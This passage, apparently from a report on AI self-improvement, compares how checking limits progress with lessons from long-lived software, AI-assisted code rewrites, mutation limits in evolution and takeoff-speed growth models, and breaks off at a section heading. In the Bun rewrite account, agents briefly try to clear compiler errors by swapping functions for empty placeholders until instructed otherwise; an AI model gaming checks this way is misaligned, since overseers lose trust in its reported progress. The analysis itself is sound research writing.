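A copy is even easier to check than a speed-up. A developer can compare checksums, short numbers calculated from a whole file, because changing a single weight will almost certainly change the checksum. But copies with the same checksum can still behave differently, because they may run on different chips with different software. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and the compiler fault affected only one of them.

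Copies are most useful when good answers are quick to recognize. If one attempt at a problem succeeds 5% of the time, 60 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of at least one success. But someone still has to identify the successful attempt, and if checking each one requires a long experiment, the amount of checking grows in proportion to the number of attempts.

They may also repeat each other's work. If 100 copies each choose at random from 100 equally promising ideas, they will try only about 63 different ideas on average. Assigning ideas in advance avoids this, but then the copies have to agree on a list and share what they learn. Ten agents form 45 pairs, while 1,000 agents form almost 500,000, so the agents in a large group can't all talk to each other. Dividing the group into teams reduces the communication but makes it more likely that one team won't know what another has found.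 Anthropic, where people already work with many agents, says its staff now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue.

Some work also has to happen in order. Suppose 5% of a project consists of steps that each depend on the last, and copies can divide the rest perfectly. The table uses Amdahl's law to compare adding copies with running a single copy faster.

| Increase | Project speed with that many copies | Project speed with one copy running that much faster |
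|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 16.8 times | 100 times |
| 1,000 times | 19.6 times | 1,000 times |

Adding copies can never make the project go more than 20 times as fast. A faster copy also speeds up the steps that must be done in order, but it still has to wait for experiments it can't speed up.

A speed-up that halves the computing a program needs can let it run twice as fast or leave room for a second copy. But memory can limit the number of copies. In the KernelBench retests, Zhang and colleagues found that 28% of the best model's correct kernels needed more memory than PyTorch's versions.

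### When copies check each other

Extra copies can review one another's work, and this would speed up the loop if their mistakes were independent. If each reviewer misses 20% of faults, three independent reviewers would together miss only 0.8%.

Identical copies are unlikely to make independent errors, because they have the same training and weights. Suppose half of the faults that one copy misses are missed by every copy. Three copies then miss about 10% of all faults, and so do a thousand. Giving the copies different instructions or information might help, but it can't reveal a fault that the model doesn't detect under any instructions.

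The session bug is a small piece of evidence that adding a different model can help more than adding copies of the same one. When Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty change and the related code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 didn't. This is only one bug, and Opus 4.7 may have found it because it is more capable, not merely because it is different. In a self-improving system, the newest model may have to review its own changes because no stronger model exists yet.

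Conventional programs that compare two outputs don't have this weakness. The comparison requires no judgment from a model, so it can catch mistakes that every copy would overlook. Lange and colleagues tuned language models to judge whether kernels were correct without running them, and the models were right 73 to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error. This helped discard bad kernels quickly, since compiling each one took at least a minute, but the system still ran the remaining kernels on real chips.

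### How far speed and numbers can go

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could far exceed human intelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better. Exact speed-ups lead toward speed superintelligence and extra copies lead toward collective superintelligence, but neither makes any individual copy better at thinking.

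That could still produce a very large change. If exact speed-ups made a model ten times as efficient to run, a company could run ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips, without testing whether any of them had become more capable. If the model was already as good as a human researcher, a large enough group of fast copies would be superintelligent in Bostrom's first two senses.

But the gains from exact speed-ups can't compound forever. If a program already uses 40% of a chip's maximum calculating speed, rearranging the same calculations can make it at most 2.5 times as fast. Going further requires fewer calculations, and even a famous discovery may not reduce them by much. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain four-by-four matrices with 48 multiplications, about 2% fewer than the 49 that the best general method had needed since 1969.

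After that, the system needs more or better chips, or a model that works differently. Chips take time to design and manufacture. Changing the model can bring much larger gains, as the move to Transformers did, but the new model can no longer be assumed to be as competent as the old one.

Bostrom argued that any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. So faster and more numerous minds might drive the early stages of an intelligence explosion and then do the work needed to continue it. They could propose better minds much faster than people can, but would then have to find out which proposals were improvements.

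## What long-lived software suggests about errors that accumulate

No practical check catches every fault, so a system that keeps modifying itself will build some upgrades on top of earlier mistakes. Programmers have faced this problem for decades in large programs that many people repair and extend. In some of these programs, each change took more work than the last, but others grew at an increasing rate for years.

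### Twenty releases of OS/360

OS/360 was an operating system for IBM's mainframe computers. Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, analyzed 21 sets of measurements from its releases. They counted the system's modules (its separate units of code) and how many of them programmers had worked on for each release. They found three trends:

- Each release added about 200 modules on average.
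- Programmers worked on about 11 modules a day, and this rate stayed nearly constant despite changes in tools, methods and staffing.
- For release number *R*, programmers worked on a share of all modules equal to about 0.14 + 0.0012*R*².

Together, these trends imply that the same amount of growth took far more work later. For the fifth release, programmers worked on 17% of about 1,760 modules, or about 300, which would take 27 days. For the twentieth, they worked on 62% of about 4,760 modules, or about 2,950, which would take 268 days. These figures are rough because there were few data points and work on successive releases often overlapped.

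Attempts to grow the system faster went badly. Three releases each added more than about 400 modules. The first was so poor that IBM had to follow it with an unplanned clean-up release. The other two were late and performed disappointingly, and after one of them the system split into at least two separate ones.

### Why changes get harder

Lehman generalized from such data to a set of "laws of software evolution", which he revised until 1996. Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution*, give the final wording of all eight. Three of them concern accumulating errors:

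- *Continuing change.* A system "must be continually adapted, or else it becomes progressively less satisfactory in use".
- *Increasing complexity.* As developers change a system, "its complexity increases and becomes more difficult to evolve", unless they do work "to maintain or reduce the complexity".
- *Declining quality.* Unless developers rigorously adapt a system to changes in its environment, its quality "will appear to be declining".

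The laws apply only to programs that deal with human activity or some other part of the real world, which keeps changing. A program with a fixed and complete specification, such as one that sorts a list, is finished once it is correct. An AI assistant is the first kind of program, though the matrix multiplication code inside it is closer to the second.

Complexity increases because a new part can interact with the parts already there. Suppose each new part affects 5% of the existing ones. A developer who adds the 100th part has to check about five interactions, but one who adds the 1,000th has to check about 50. If the developers keep the design clean enough that each new part affects only five others, the check stays the same size as the software grows. Keeping the design clean takes work that adds no features, and a team in a hurry can skip that work.

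Repairs add faults too. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of OS/360, estimated in *The Mythical Man-Month* that fixing a defect has a 20 to 50% chance of introducing another. In the passage, which Software Quotes reproduces, he explains that a fault that shows up in one place often has effects throughout the system that a quick repair overlooks, and that the person making the repair usually didn't write the code.

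If each repair has a chance *q* of creating one new fault, which then needs its own repair, getting rid of a fault takes an average of

$$1+q+q^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-q}$$

repairs. With Brooks's figures, that is between 1.25 and 2, so repairs take up to twice as much work as they seem to but do eventually finish. They would never finish if each one created at least one new fault on average. This is the same kind of threshold as Yudkowsky's *k*, except that here the developer wants the chain reaction to die out.

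Faults can also hide one another. In Belady and Lehman's model of how faults spread, developers can't detect some faults until they have repaired others. The compiler fault behind some of Claude's bad answers in 2025 was hidden in a similar way. Belady and Lehman also warned that making too many changes without exposing them to real users leads to related faults that are much harder to sort out. This is another reason to be careful about bundling upgrades.

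### Which of the laws held up

Lehman based the first laws on OS/360 alone. Herraiz and colleagues describe one of the first broad tests, a 1988 doctoral thesis by Pirzada on several versions of the Unix operating system. All the versions kept changing, but the commercial ones grew more slowly as they aged, while the academic ones grew faster and faster. Pirzada blamed the deterioration on commercial pressure rather than size or age.

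Linux's growth was a bigger surprise. Godfrey and Tu, in *Evolution in Open Source Software*, examined 96 versions of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, released from 1994 to early 2000. They expected growth to slow, partly because volunteers did much of the work without careful planning. Instead, it sped up as the kernel went from about 165,000 lines of code to over two million. Their fitted curve puts growth at about 250 lines a day at the start and over 1,100 a day by the end, not counting comments and blank lines.

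That doesn't necessarily mean each change stayed easy. Linux attracted hundreds of contributors, and if enough people join a project, it can grow faster even while each change takes more effort. Also, nearly all of the largest files were drivers, which let the kernel work with a particular hardware device, and a new driver probably interacts with little of the existing code. Godfrey and Tu mention an opposite case, the programming language Perl, whose maintainers had begun a massive redesign because they considered its core almost impossible to maintain.

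Herraiz and colleagues compare nine studies of open-source software. All nine supported the law of continuing change, and eight contradicted the law of increasing complexity. Only four reached a conclusion on the law of declining quality, which one supported and three contradicted. In a 2010 study of Linux, Israeli and Feitelson found that average complexity was falling and that the code was becoming easier to maintain by a standard measure. But the average fell because developers had added many small, simple functions, so the complicated parts may not have become any simpler.

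Several of the studies that contradicted the law of increasing complexity measured only a program's size over time. Lehman called the Linux result an anomaly and objected to counting lines of code, but he never specified how to measure complexity. The law is also hard to refute, because a program that stays simple is consistent with it if developers worked to keep it simple.

Changes to a large program can keep getting harder to make, as they did with OS/360, but some projects avoid this for many years, so the record doesn't support a general rule. For a self-improving AI, much depends on how much of its effort has to go into keeping itself simple.

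### How well the comparison fits an AI

The comparison with long-lived software fits an AI's harness best, because the harness is ordinary software. An agent that adds a tool, an instruction or a special case after every failure is patching a program. The model that lost skills by repeatedly rewriting its notes shows how quickly damage from such patches can build up.

The comparison with long-lived software fits a model's weights less well. A neural network has no neat modules that a developer can repair one at a time. A round of training can change every weight, so the share of the system affected is 100% from the start and can't rise as it did in OS/360. Training also adjusts the weights to work together, whereas a programmer's patch leaves the surrounding code as it was. But without modules, a developer can't assume that a change leaves any ability untouched, and has to test widely after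 even a small round of fine-tuning.

A successor with newly trained weights also doesn't inherit the patches made to the old weights. In that respect, training a new model is like throwing out an old program and writing another. But developers may still reuse things that people have patched for years, such as the training code, the data-filtering rules and the tests. If they train the successor on an older model's answers, it can also learn some of that model's mistakes.

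### An AI agent in an old codebase

In May 2025, Microsoft's .NET team began using a GitHub coding agent on the core of .NET, a platform for building and running programs. The code has millions of lines in several languages. According to a summary by daily.dev, the agent proposed 878 changes over ten months, and the team accepted 535 of them.

The agent did best at cleaning up and removing code, where about 85% of its changes succeeded, compared with 55% of its attempts to make the code faster. This is encouraging because Lehman thought cleanup could hold complexity down. If AI makes cleanup take much less effort, developers have less reason to skip it. But the agent was good at well-defined, mechanical tasks and weak at judging how the parts of a system should fit together, which large simplifications require.

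About two-thirds of the lines the agent added were tests. Tests make later changes easier to check, but the team found that the agent's tests may enforce incorrect behavior. Such a test does more harm than an ordinary bug because it wrongly fails changes that would fix the problem. These results measure whether reviewers accepted each change, so they can't show whether the code became harder to modify over the ten months.

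### Rewriting half a million lines in 11 days

In their original law of continuing change, Belady and Lehman wrote that people keep changing a system until it is "more cost effective to freeze and recreate it". Recreating a large program used to take years, so developers seldom did it.

In May 2026, the engineer Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Bun was 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig, and Sumner wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that the job would have taken three engineers a year. With up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, the rewrite took 11 days and about $165,000 worth of computing at Anthropic's public prices.

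Most of that time went into making the new code work. According to the project's log, the agents added about 758,000 lines in nine hours on May 4, but none of that code ran yet. One agent wrote each piece, and two others, which saw only the change, looked for reasons it was wrong. The agents then fixed some 16,000 compiler errors. At one point they tried to get rid of the errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders, until Sumner changed their instructions. They also worked through the failing tests, and the new version passed the whole test suite on May 14.

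Bun's tests made this possible. They contain more than a million checks, and Sumner confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any. Because the tests are written in TypeScript and check Bun's behavior from outside, they work whatever language Bun is written in.

The new version still had 19 known regressions, things that used to work and no longer did. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the agents left in a temporary value that cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects reached that limit, which exposed an old mistake in the Zig code that had been almost impossible to trigger. Developers have fixed all 19 regressions, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one.

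Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, asked in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why anyone should trust the tests to find bugs in a million new lines when they had missed so many in the old code. The regressions support his objection. But the tests mainly had to show that the new program behaved like the old one, which is easier than showing that either is free of bugs. Rust's compiler also provided a check that the old code never had.

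This was a limited case of self-modification, because Claude Code runs on Bun. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, reports that Claude Code switched to the new version of Bun on June 17 and started up 10% faster on Linux, and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) looked inside the Claude Code program in July and found the names of 563 Rust files.

GitHub took a more gradual approach with the software that runs its Copilot agent. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes moving it to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. The work took about 14 and a half weeks and $120,000 in AI usage, according to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026), and no person read all of the new code. In GitHub's benchmarks, the new version ran at least three times as fast. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ,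 2026) reports that the team made the switch in 128 separate changes, with automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout.

### Does cheap rewriting escape the problem?

A simple model shows how much it could help. Suppose the *n*th change since the last rewrite takes *cn* hours to check, and a rewrite takes *W* hours and makes the system simple again. If developers rewrite the system after every *N* changes, the average time per change is about

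$$\frac{W}{N}+\frac{cN}{2},$$

which is lowest when *N* = √(2*W*/*c*). With *c* at one hour and *W* at 5,000 hours, the best plan is to rewrite after every 100 changes, for an average of 100 hours per change. If AI reduces a rewrite to 50 hours, the best plan is to rewrite after every ten changes, and the average falls to ten hours. In either case the average stops rising, so accumulated complexity wouldn't keep slowing the loop.

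In the model, a rewrite removes the complexity, but in practice neither a new language nor a fast rewrite guarantees this. Sumner kept Bun's old structure so that the team would still understand the code and the agents could compare it with the original. The rewrite got rid of many memory errors but left most of the connections between parts as they were. The team plans to improve the structure gradually.

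A complete redesign has less to copy from. Modern Descartes' *What's in a codebase?* argues that the existing code is the most faithful specification of a product, because it records what users and engineers actually deal with. Developers who abandon the code's structure have to know which of its behaviors matter, and a thorough set of tests is the best substitute for that knowledge. sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite* describes how one engineer spent about a week and $1,100 on AI to recreate 94% of the programming interface of Next.js, a popular tool for building websites. The project's developers named four conditions that made this possible, including a well-specified interface to copy, and thought the project would have gone much worse if any one of them had been missing.

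Many old systems don't meet such conditions. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* discusses a Microsoft job advertisement with the slogan "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code", and calls it dangerously naive to expect a few engineers to modernize a multi-million-line system in months. The Bun rewrite roughly matched the advertised pace, so that speed is possible for a program with excellent tests. A bank's payment system with few tests and no living author would be much harder to rewrite.

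When code is easy to rewrite, part of the problem therefore moves into the tests. Developers can replace the code every month, but the tests have to last from one version to the next and can accumulate mistakes and outdated assumptions. An AI can't safely regenerate them from the current code, because it would turn the code's bugs into requirements.

Both of these rewrites were also meant to preserve what a program does, so they are more like speed-ups than gains in ability. When a self-improving AI replaces itself with a version meant to be more capable, the old tests can show that the new version has kept the abilities they cover, but someone still has to write new tests to find out what it has gained.

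## What limits on mutation in evolution suggest

Every organism copies its genome, a long sequence of chemical units called bases, and passes the copy to its offspring. Copying errors, or mutations, are harmful far more often than helpful. Natural selection removes harmful mutations because organisms that carry them leave fewer descendants, but it can't keep up if the mutations arise too fast. Biologists have worked out several limits on how many errors a line of descent can tolerate. Similar limits might apply to an AI that builds each version of itself from the last.

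### Mutational load

In 1937 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed that the harm mutations do to a species depends on how often they occur and hardly at all on how bad each one is (reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers*, Haldane, 1990). A mutation that always kills its carrier causes one death and disappears immediately. A mutation that kills one carrier in a thousand spreads to about a thousand carriers before it disappears, so it also causes about one death. *Our load of mutations* (Muller, 1950) named this harm "load".

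Suppose each newborn gets an average of *U* new harmful mutations, and each mutation acts independently of the others. For a large population that reproduces without sex, the size of the load follows in four steps:

1. By the standard formula for rare, independent events, a share *e*^(−*U*) of newborns get no new mutations.
2. If a mutation-free parent has *w* surviving offspring on average, *w e*^(−*U*) of them are also mutation-free.
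3. The mutation-free group keeps a constant size only if that number is 1, so *w* = *e*^*U*.
4. The whole population also stays constant, so the average organism leaves one surviving offspring. Its fitness, compared with that of a mutation-free organism, is therefore 1/*e*^*U*, or *e*^(−*U*).

According to *Does Mutation Rate Depend on Itself?*, the result also holds for sexual populations, as long as mutations don't strengthen or weaken each other's effects. With a *U* of 1, average fitness is about 37% of what it would be without mutations. Haldane estimated that fruit flies lose about 4% of their fitness this way, and suggested that a species has to accept this loss to be able to evolve further.

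The formula gives strange results for people. *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* (Matheson, Hernández and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each person has 2 to 10 new harmful mutations. If *U* is 5, the formula implies that someone with no harmful mutations would have to leave 148 times as many surviving children as the average person. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* argues that the formula isn't relevant to humans, because no such person would exist. The formula may suit many microbes, in which harmful mutations are so rare that most individuals could have none.

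### Eigen's error threshold

Copying errors can also cause a more drastic failure, destroying all the information in a genome. In *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules* (Eigen, 1971), the chemist Manfred Eigen asked how long a self-copying molecule could be before this happened. In the simplest version of his model, one sequence copies itself σ times as fast as every other. It has *L* sites, and each site has probability ε of being copied wrongly.

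1. The chance of copying all *L* sites correctly is (1 − ε)^*L*, or about *e*^(−ε*L*).
2. For every copy that a competitor makes, the best sequence makes σ copies, and σ*e*^(−ε*L*) of them are perfect.
3. The best sequence persists only if that number is above 1.
4. Taking logarithms gives

$$L<\frac{\ln\sigma}{\varepsilon}.$$

With a σ of 10 and an error rate of 0.001, the limit is about 2,300 sites. Halving the error rate doubles the limit to 4,600. Doubling it through faster copying instead would take a σ of 100. So as a genome grows, each site has to be copied more accurately, as Eigen concluded.

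Past the threshold, the best sequence disappears even though it still copies itself fastest. At 4,600 sites with the original values, only 1% of its copies are perfect, so it makes 0.1 perfect copies for each copy a competitor makes. According to *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, a finite population then drifts from one sequence to another instead of staying near the best one.

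Eigen argued that a system evolves fastest when it copies only just accurately enough to keep what it has gained. He reasoned that a perfect copier could never produce anything better than itself.

The sharp threshold depends on a crude assumption. *Quasispecies Made Simple* explains that Eigen's classic result treats all sequences with at least one error as equally fit. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* points out that most studies of the threshold make this assumption, which also rules out lethal mutations. Under other assumptions the threshold can move or vanish, but the 2007 paper *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* reports that it can still exist when lethal mutations are included.

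An AI system with one faulty tool is usually much better than one with a thousand faults, so a system's ability would probably decline gradually as faults accumulated instead of collapsing when the system reached a particular size.

### Muller's ratchet and the drift barrier

Eigen's threshold would exist even in an infinite population. A finite population can lose its best members by chance at a much lower error rate. If organisms reproduce asexually, all those with the fewest harmful mutations may happen to die without offspring. Mutations rarely reverse, so that group is unlikely to reappear, and the next-best group becomes the best until it dies out too. Biologists call this process Muller's ratchet.

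Mild mutations turn the ratchet most easily. By a standard formula, a population of *N* organisms has about *N e*^(−*U*/*s*) mutation-free members, where *s* is the fitness lost to each mutation. In a population of a million with a *U* of 0.1, about 370,000 organisms have no mutations if each mutation lowers fitness by 10%. If each lowers it by only 1%, selection removes mutations more slowly, and about 45 have none. Those 45 could easily all die by chance. Sex counteracts the ratchet, because two parents with different mutations can have a child with neither.

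Real genomes follow the pattern that Eigen's formula requires. In 1991 the geneticist John Drake observed that microbes whose genome sizes differ by a factor of thousands have about the same number of mutations per genome, roughly one for every 300 copies, so the larger genomes have fewer errors per base. But these mutation rates are all far below Eigen's threshold. At one mutation per 300 copies, the best sequence would need an advantage of only about 0.3% to persist, so something else must determine the rates.

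Michael Lynch's drift-barrier hypothesis offers an explanation. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection favors more accurate copying. But as copying gets more accurate, fewer errors remain to prevent, and each further refinement brings a smaller benefit. Eventually the benefit is so small that chance determines whether the refinement spreads.

*The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* reports Lynch's estimate that, in a sexual species, selection acts against a gene that causes extra mutations only for the harm they do in a single generation. After that, most of the mutations are in organisms that don't carry the gene. Suppose a genetic refinement prevents one mutation in every 100 offspring, and each mutation would have lowered fitness by 0.1%. The refinement's advantage is then one part in 100,000. In a population of size *N*, chance usually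 outweighs an advantage smaller than about 1/(2*N*), so the refinement needs a population of at least 50,000 or so. A further refinement that prevents half as many mutations needs at least 100,000 or so.

The main evidence for the hypothesis is that mutation rates are lower in species with larger effective populations, where chance plays a weaker role. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* describes the two as roughly inversely proportional across a thousandfold range. In *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, researchers deleted an important DNA repair system from bacteria, and some populations soon evolved lower mutation rates by other means, which suggests that chemistry isn't what stops DNA copying from becoming more accurate. However, *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* casts doubt on whether the hypothesis explains the differences among mammals.

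### Yudkowsky's speed limit and its corrections

Yudkowsky tried to turn mutational load into a limit on how much evolution can achieve. In late 2007 he wrote a series of blog posts about how slow and wasteful evolution is compared with human design. One quoted the biologist Cynthia Kenyon, who had said that a graduate student can do things in an hour that evolution couldn't do in a billion years. The next day's post, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (Yudkowsky, 2007), contained a calculation:

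1. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive, selection has picked one possibility in eight, which amounts to three bits of information. For mammals, Yudkowsky estimated about one bit per generation, shared by the whole population.
2. Each harmful mutation eventually costs one death, as Haldane had argued.
3. Mammals miscopy about one base in 100 million. A genome with 100 million meaningful bases would therefore get about one new harmful mutation per copy, roughly as many as one bit of selection could remove.
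4. A base holds two bits, so the meaningful part of the human genome would have to fit in 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check this, and it didn't give the expected results. Wei Dai, a reader, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information a sexual population could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate quadrupled the information. If that held in general, the whole human genome of three billion bases could be meaningful. Yudkowsky added a warning to the post and asked readers not to cite the calculation.

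According to a later summary on LessWrong, the likely mistake is overlooking that one death can remove many mutations, even if no mutation is removed without a death. Suppose organisms carry an average of 100 harmful mutations, with a standard deviation of 10. If only the half with fewer mutations reproduces, the parents average about 92, so one round of selection offsets about eight new mutations per organism. Sex then reshuffles the remaining mutations, which creates new differences for the next round to act on.

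This result assumes random mating and perfect removal of the less fit half, which real selection doesn't achieve. It also depends on sexual reproduction. When another reader, Tom McCabe, ran the simulation without sex, the results matched the simple inverse relationship that Yudkowsky had predicted, and the population maintained only about a third as much information.

The one-bit speed limit has a similar weakness. *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript* (Worden, 2022) cites a result by the physicist David MacKay that a population gains about one bit per generation through mutation alone, but about √*G* bits if it also reshuffles its genes, where *G* is the genome's size in bits. For a genome of 100 million bits, that would be roughly 10,000 bits per generation.

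Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a general upper limit on how fast selection can add information to a population. They found that selection is most efficient when it acts weakly on each part of the genome, as it can when a trait depends on many genes with small effects.

The correction also matters for testing. A developer who combines parts from several candidates and tests the combinations can discard many faults by rejecting one bad combination, and so doesn't need as many tests as there are faults.

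### From genomes to AI systems

To apply these results to self-modification, replace each term with its nearest equivalent.

| Evolution | Self-modification |
|---|---|
| Site in a genome | Component, such as a tool, an instruction or a piece of code |
| Harmful mutation | Faulty change |
| Selection | Testing |
| Extra offspring of the best sequence | Candidates built for each version adopted |

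Suppose a developer rebuilds all *n* components for every new version, and each one has a probability ε of coming out faulty. The developer builds *k* candidates and has a perfect test for finding one without faults. On average, *k e*^(−ε*n*) candidates are fault-free, so the developer can expect at least one only if

$$n<\frac{\ln k}{\varepsilon}.$$

This is Eigen's formula with *k* in place of σ. With ten candidates and an error rate of 0.001 per component, a system can have at most about 2,300 components. To make a system ten times as large, the developer must either make a tenth as many errors per component or build about ten billion candidates. Building more candidates is therefore a very poor substitute for accuracy, and recursive self-improvement should eventually stall if it makes systems larger without making each change more reliable.

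### What a developer can do that evolution can't

That conclusion assumes that each upgrade risks an error in every component, as copying a genome does for an organism. Software copies are effectively exact, so new errors start only in the parts that the developer changes. If an upgrade changes 20 components and each change has a 1% chance of being faulty, there is an 82% chance that all 20 are sound, whether the system has a hundred components or a million. The changes can still break unchanged parts that depend on them, as happens in old software.

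Changes to an AI are also designed, unlike mutations, which are random. A designer can avoid changes that obviously won't work, which lowers the error rate before testing begins. Design doesn't prevent all errors, though, since many of the rewrites that models proposed in Hu and Tang's experiments were harmful.

Testing parts separately makes an even larger difference. Selection can act only on whole organisms, so a good gene can disappear along with bad ones. A developer who builds 23,000 components with an error rate of 0.001 will get about 23 faulty ones. With a good test for each component, the developer can find and rebuild those, making about 23,023 components in total instead of ten billion complete systems. This works well for an AI's tools and code but badly for a neural network's weights, because nobody can test whether a single weight is correct on its own.

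Keeping old versions of a model protects against Muller's ratchet. A developer can restore last month's model from a file, whereas a lineage of organisms can't go back to an ancestor that has died out. But this helps only if someone notices that the old model was better. If a loss is too small for the tests to detect, the developer will keep building on the worse version.

A system can also correct errors deliberately. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that John von Neumann had shown in the 1950s how to build a reliable computer of any size from unreliable parts, as long as each part fails rarely enough. For example, if three copies of a component each fail independently once in 1,000 uses, a majority vote among them fails about three times in a million. Yudkowsky agreed that evolution apparently never found a way to protect whole genomes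 like this.

Such protection can still allow progress through helpful mutations. Aaronson described a scheme that corrects every mutation except one, chosen at random. An AI developer can do something simpler: copy everything exactly and make changes on purpose. But a majority vote can't catch a design mistake that is the same in all three copies.

The drift barrier seems similar to the difficulty of confirming small gains, since in both cases chance hides a slight improvement. Here too a developer has an advantage over evolution, because selection can favor better copying only through its tiny effect on the number of surviving offspring. A developer can check whether a new review procedure catches more faults by planting 1,000 faults in some code and counting how many the procedure finds, without measuring its effect on the finished system's performance.

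### Where evolution has the advantage

Natural selection favors organisms that leave more descendants, which is the only measure of success in evolution, whereas an AI developer's tests can reward the wrong thing. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues that organisms can't become more complex than the environment that selects them. Learning lets them gain information faster than selection can add it to their genes, but the same limit applies to what they learn. If this carries over to AI, a system that improves only by passing tests can't absorb more information than the tests contain, however quickly it learns.

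Selection can also act on very small differences. Haldane calculated that a researcher would have to observe at least 16 million individuals to detect a 0.1% difference in survival. Yet a dominant gene with a 0.1% advantage would spread from one individual in 100,000 to 99% of the population in 23,400 generations. Because the gene spreads gradually, nobody has to decide whether it is an improvement. A company could imitate this by running two versions of an AI side by side and gradually giving more work to the one that did better, but it would need an enormous number of tasks with reliable results.

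In Haldane's argument, a mild mutation and a severe one do a species equal harm in the end, because selection removes mutations at a rate proportional to the harm they do. Tests can take longer than this to catch mild faults, which then do more total damage than severe ones. Suppose a developer runs the same number of test tasks every week and needs one week to detect a fault that lowers the score by 10 points. If the old and new versions still get different results on as many tasks, a one-point fault takes 100 weeks to detect, because detecting a tenth of the effect requires 100 times as many trials. By then it has done ten times as much total damage as the larger fault. If the number of differing results shrinks in proportion to the fault, detection takes ten weeks and the two faults do equal damage, as in Haldane's result.

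In their simulations, Matheson and colleagues confirmed that rarer beneficial mutations of larger effect can make up for the accumulation of many slightly harmful ones, so a lineage can carry many mild faults and still improve. This fits the history of machine learning, and it is another reason why loose checking can be good enough while large improvements are still available.

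## How checking enters models of takeoff speed

Many forecasts of takeoff speed use a growth model from economics. In this model, AI accelerates its own progress only if it gets better at research faster than new improvements get harder to find. The standard version has no separate term for the effort needed to check upgrades, but one is easy to add. Whether checking stops the acceleration depends more on how fast that effort grows than on how large it is.

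### The growth model

Let *S* be the level of AI software and *R* the effort that goes into improving it. Software doubles when a developer can run twice as many copies of an AI on the same chips, or when a gain in ability helps research as much as twice as many copies would. In the model,

$$\text{growth rate of } S=k\,R^{\lambda}S^{-\beta},$$

where *k* is a constant. λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better, much like Bostrom's recalcitrance.

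While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as developers can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, *R* grows in proportion to *S*, so the growth rate is proportional to *S*^(λ−β). Progress then accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if

$$r=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}>1.$$

This ratio, the returns to software research, is also roughly the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate it from past data, before AI does any of the research.

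Software progress can be fast for a while even if each doubling takes longer than the last. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) give an example in which the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days if *r* is 3, and 41, 55, 74 and 100 days if *r* is 0.7. Even when *r* is 0.7, software becomes about 30 times better in the first year, which they consider roughly comparable to the recent pace of AI progress.

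### How well anyone knows *r*

Eth and Davidson collected estimates that Epoch AI had made for five kinds of software.

| Software | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (likely range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to image recognition, because the chess, linear programming and logic software doesn't usually rely on neural networks. But the image recognition estimate measures research effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers, which ignores changes in how good those researchers were. It also measures how efficiently developers could train a system, while the model is about how much research a system can do once it is running. Computing power was growing quickly in those years, so some of the progress may have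 come from having more chips to experiment on. Eth and Davidson's best guess is an *r* of 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 if the amount of hardware stays fixed.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts from the image recognition figure and adjusts it in five steps.

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
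| Fine-tuning, prompting and tools add further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Nobody can look for algorithms that need larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

Their estimate ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance that progress accelerates at about 60%. Several of the adjustments are guesses, and the result is close enough to 1 that a moderate change to any of them could reverse the conclusion.

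Work from 2026 hasn't moved the estimates far from the threshold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that Ho and Whitfill found central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources used for research have both roughly tripled each year. If *r* is this close to 1, even a modest slowdown from checking could matter.

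### Adding a cost of checking

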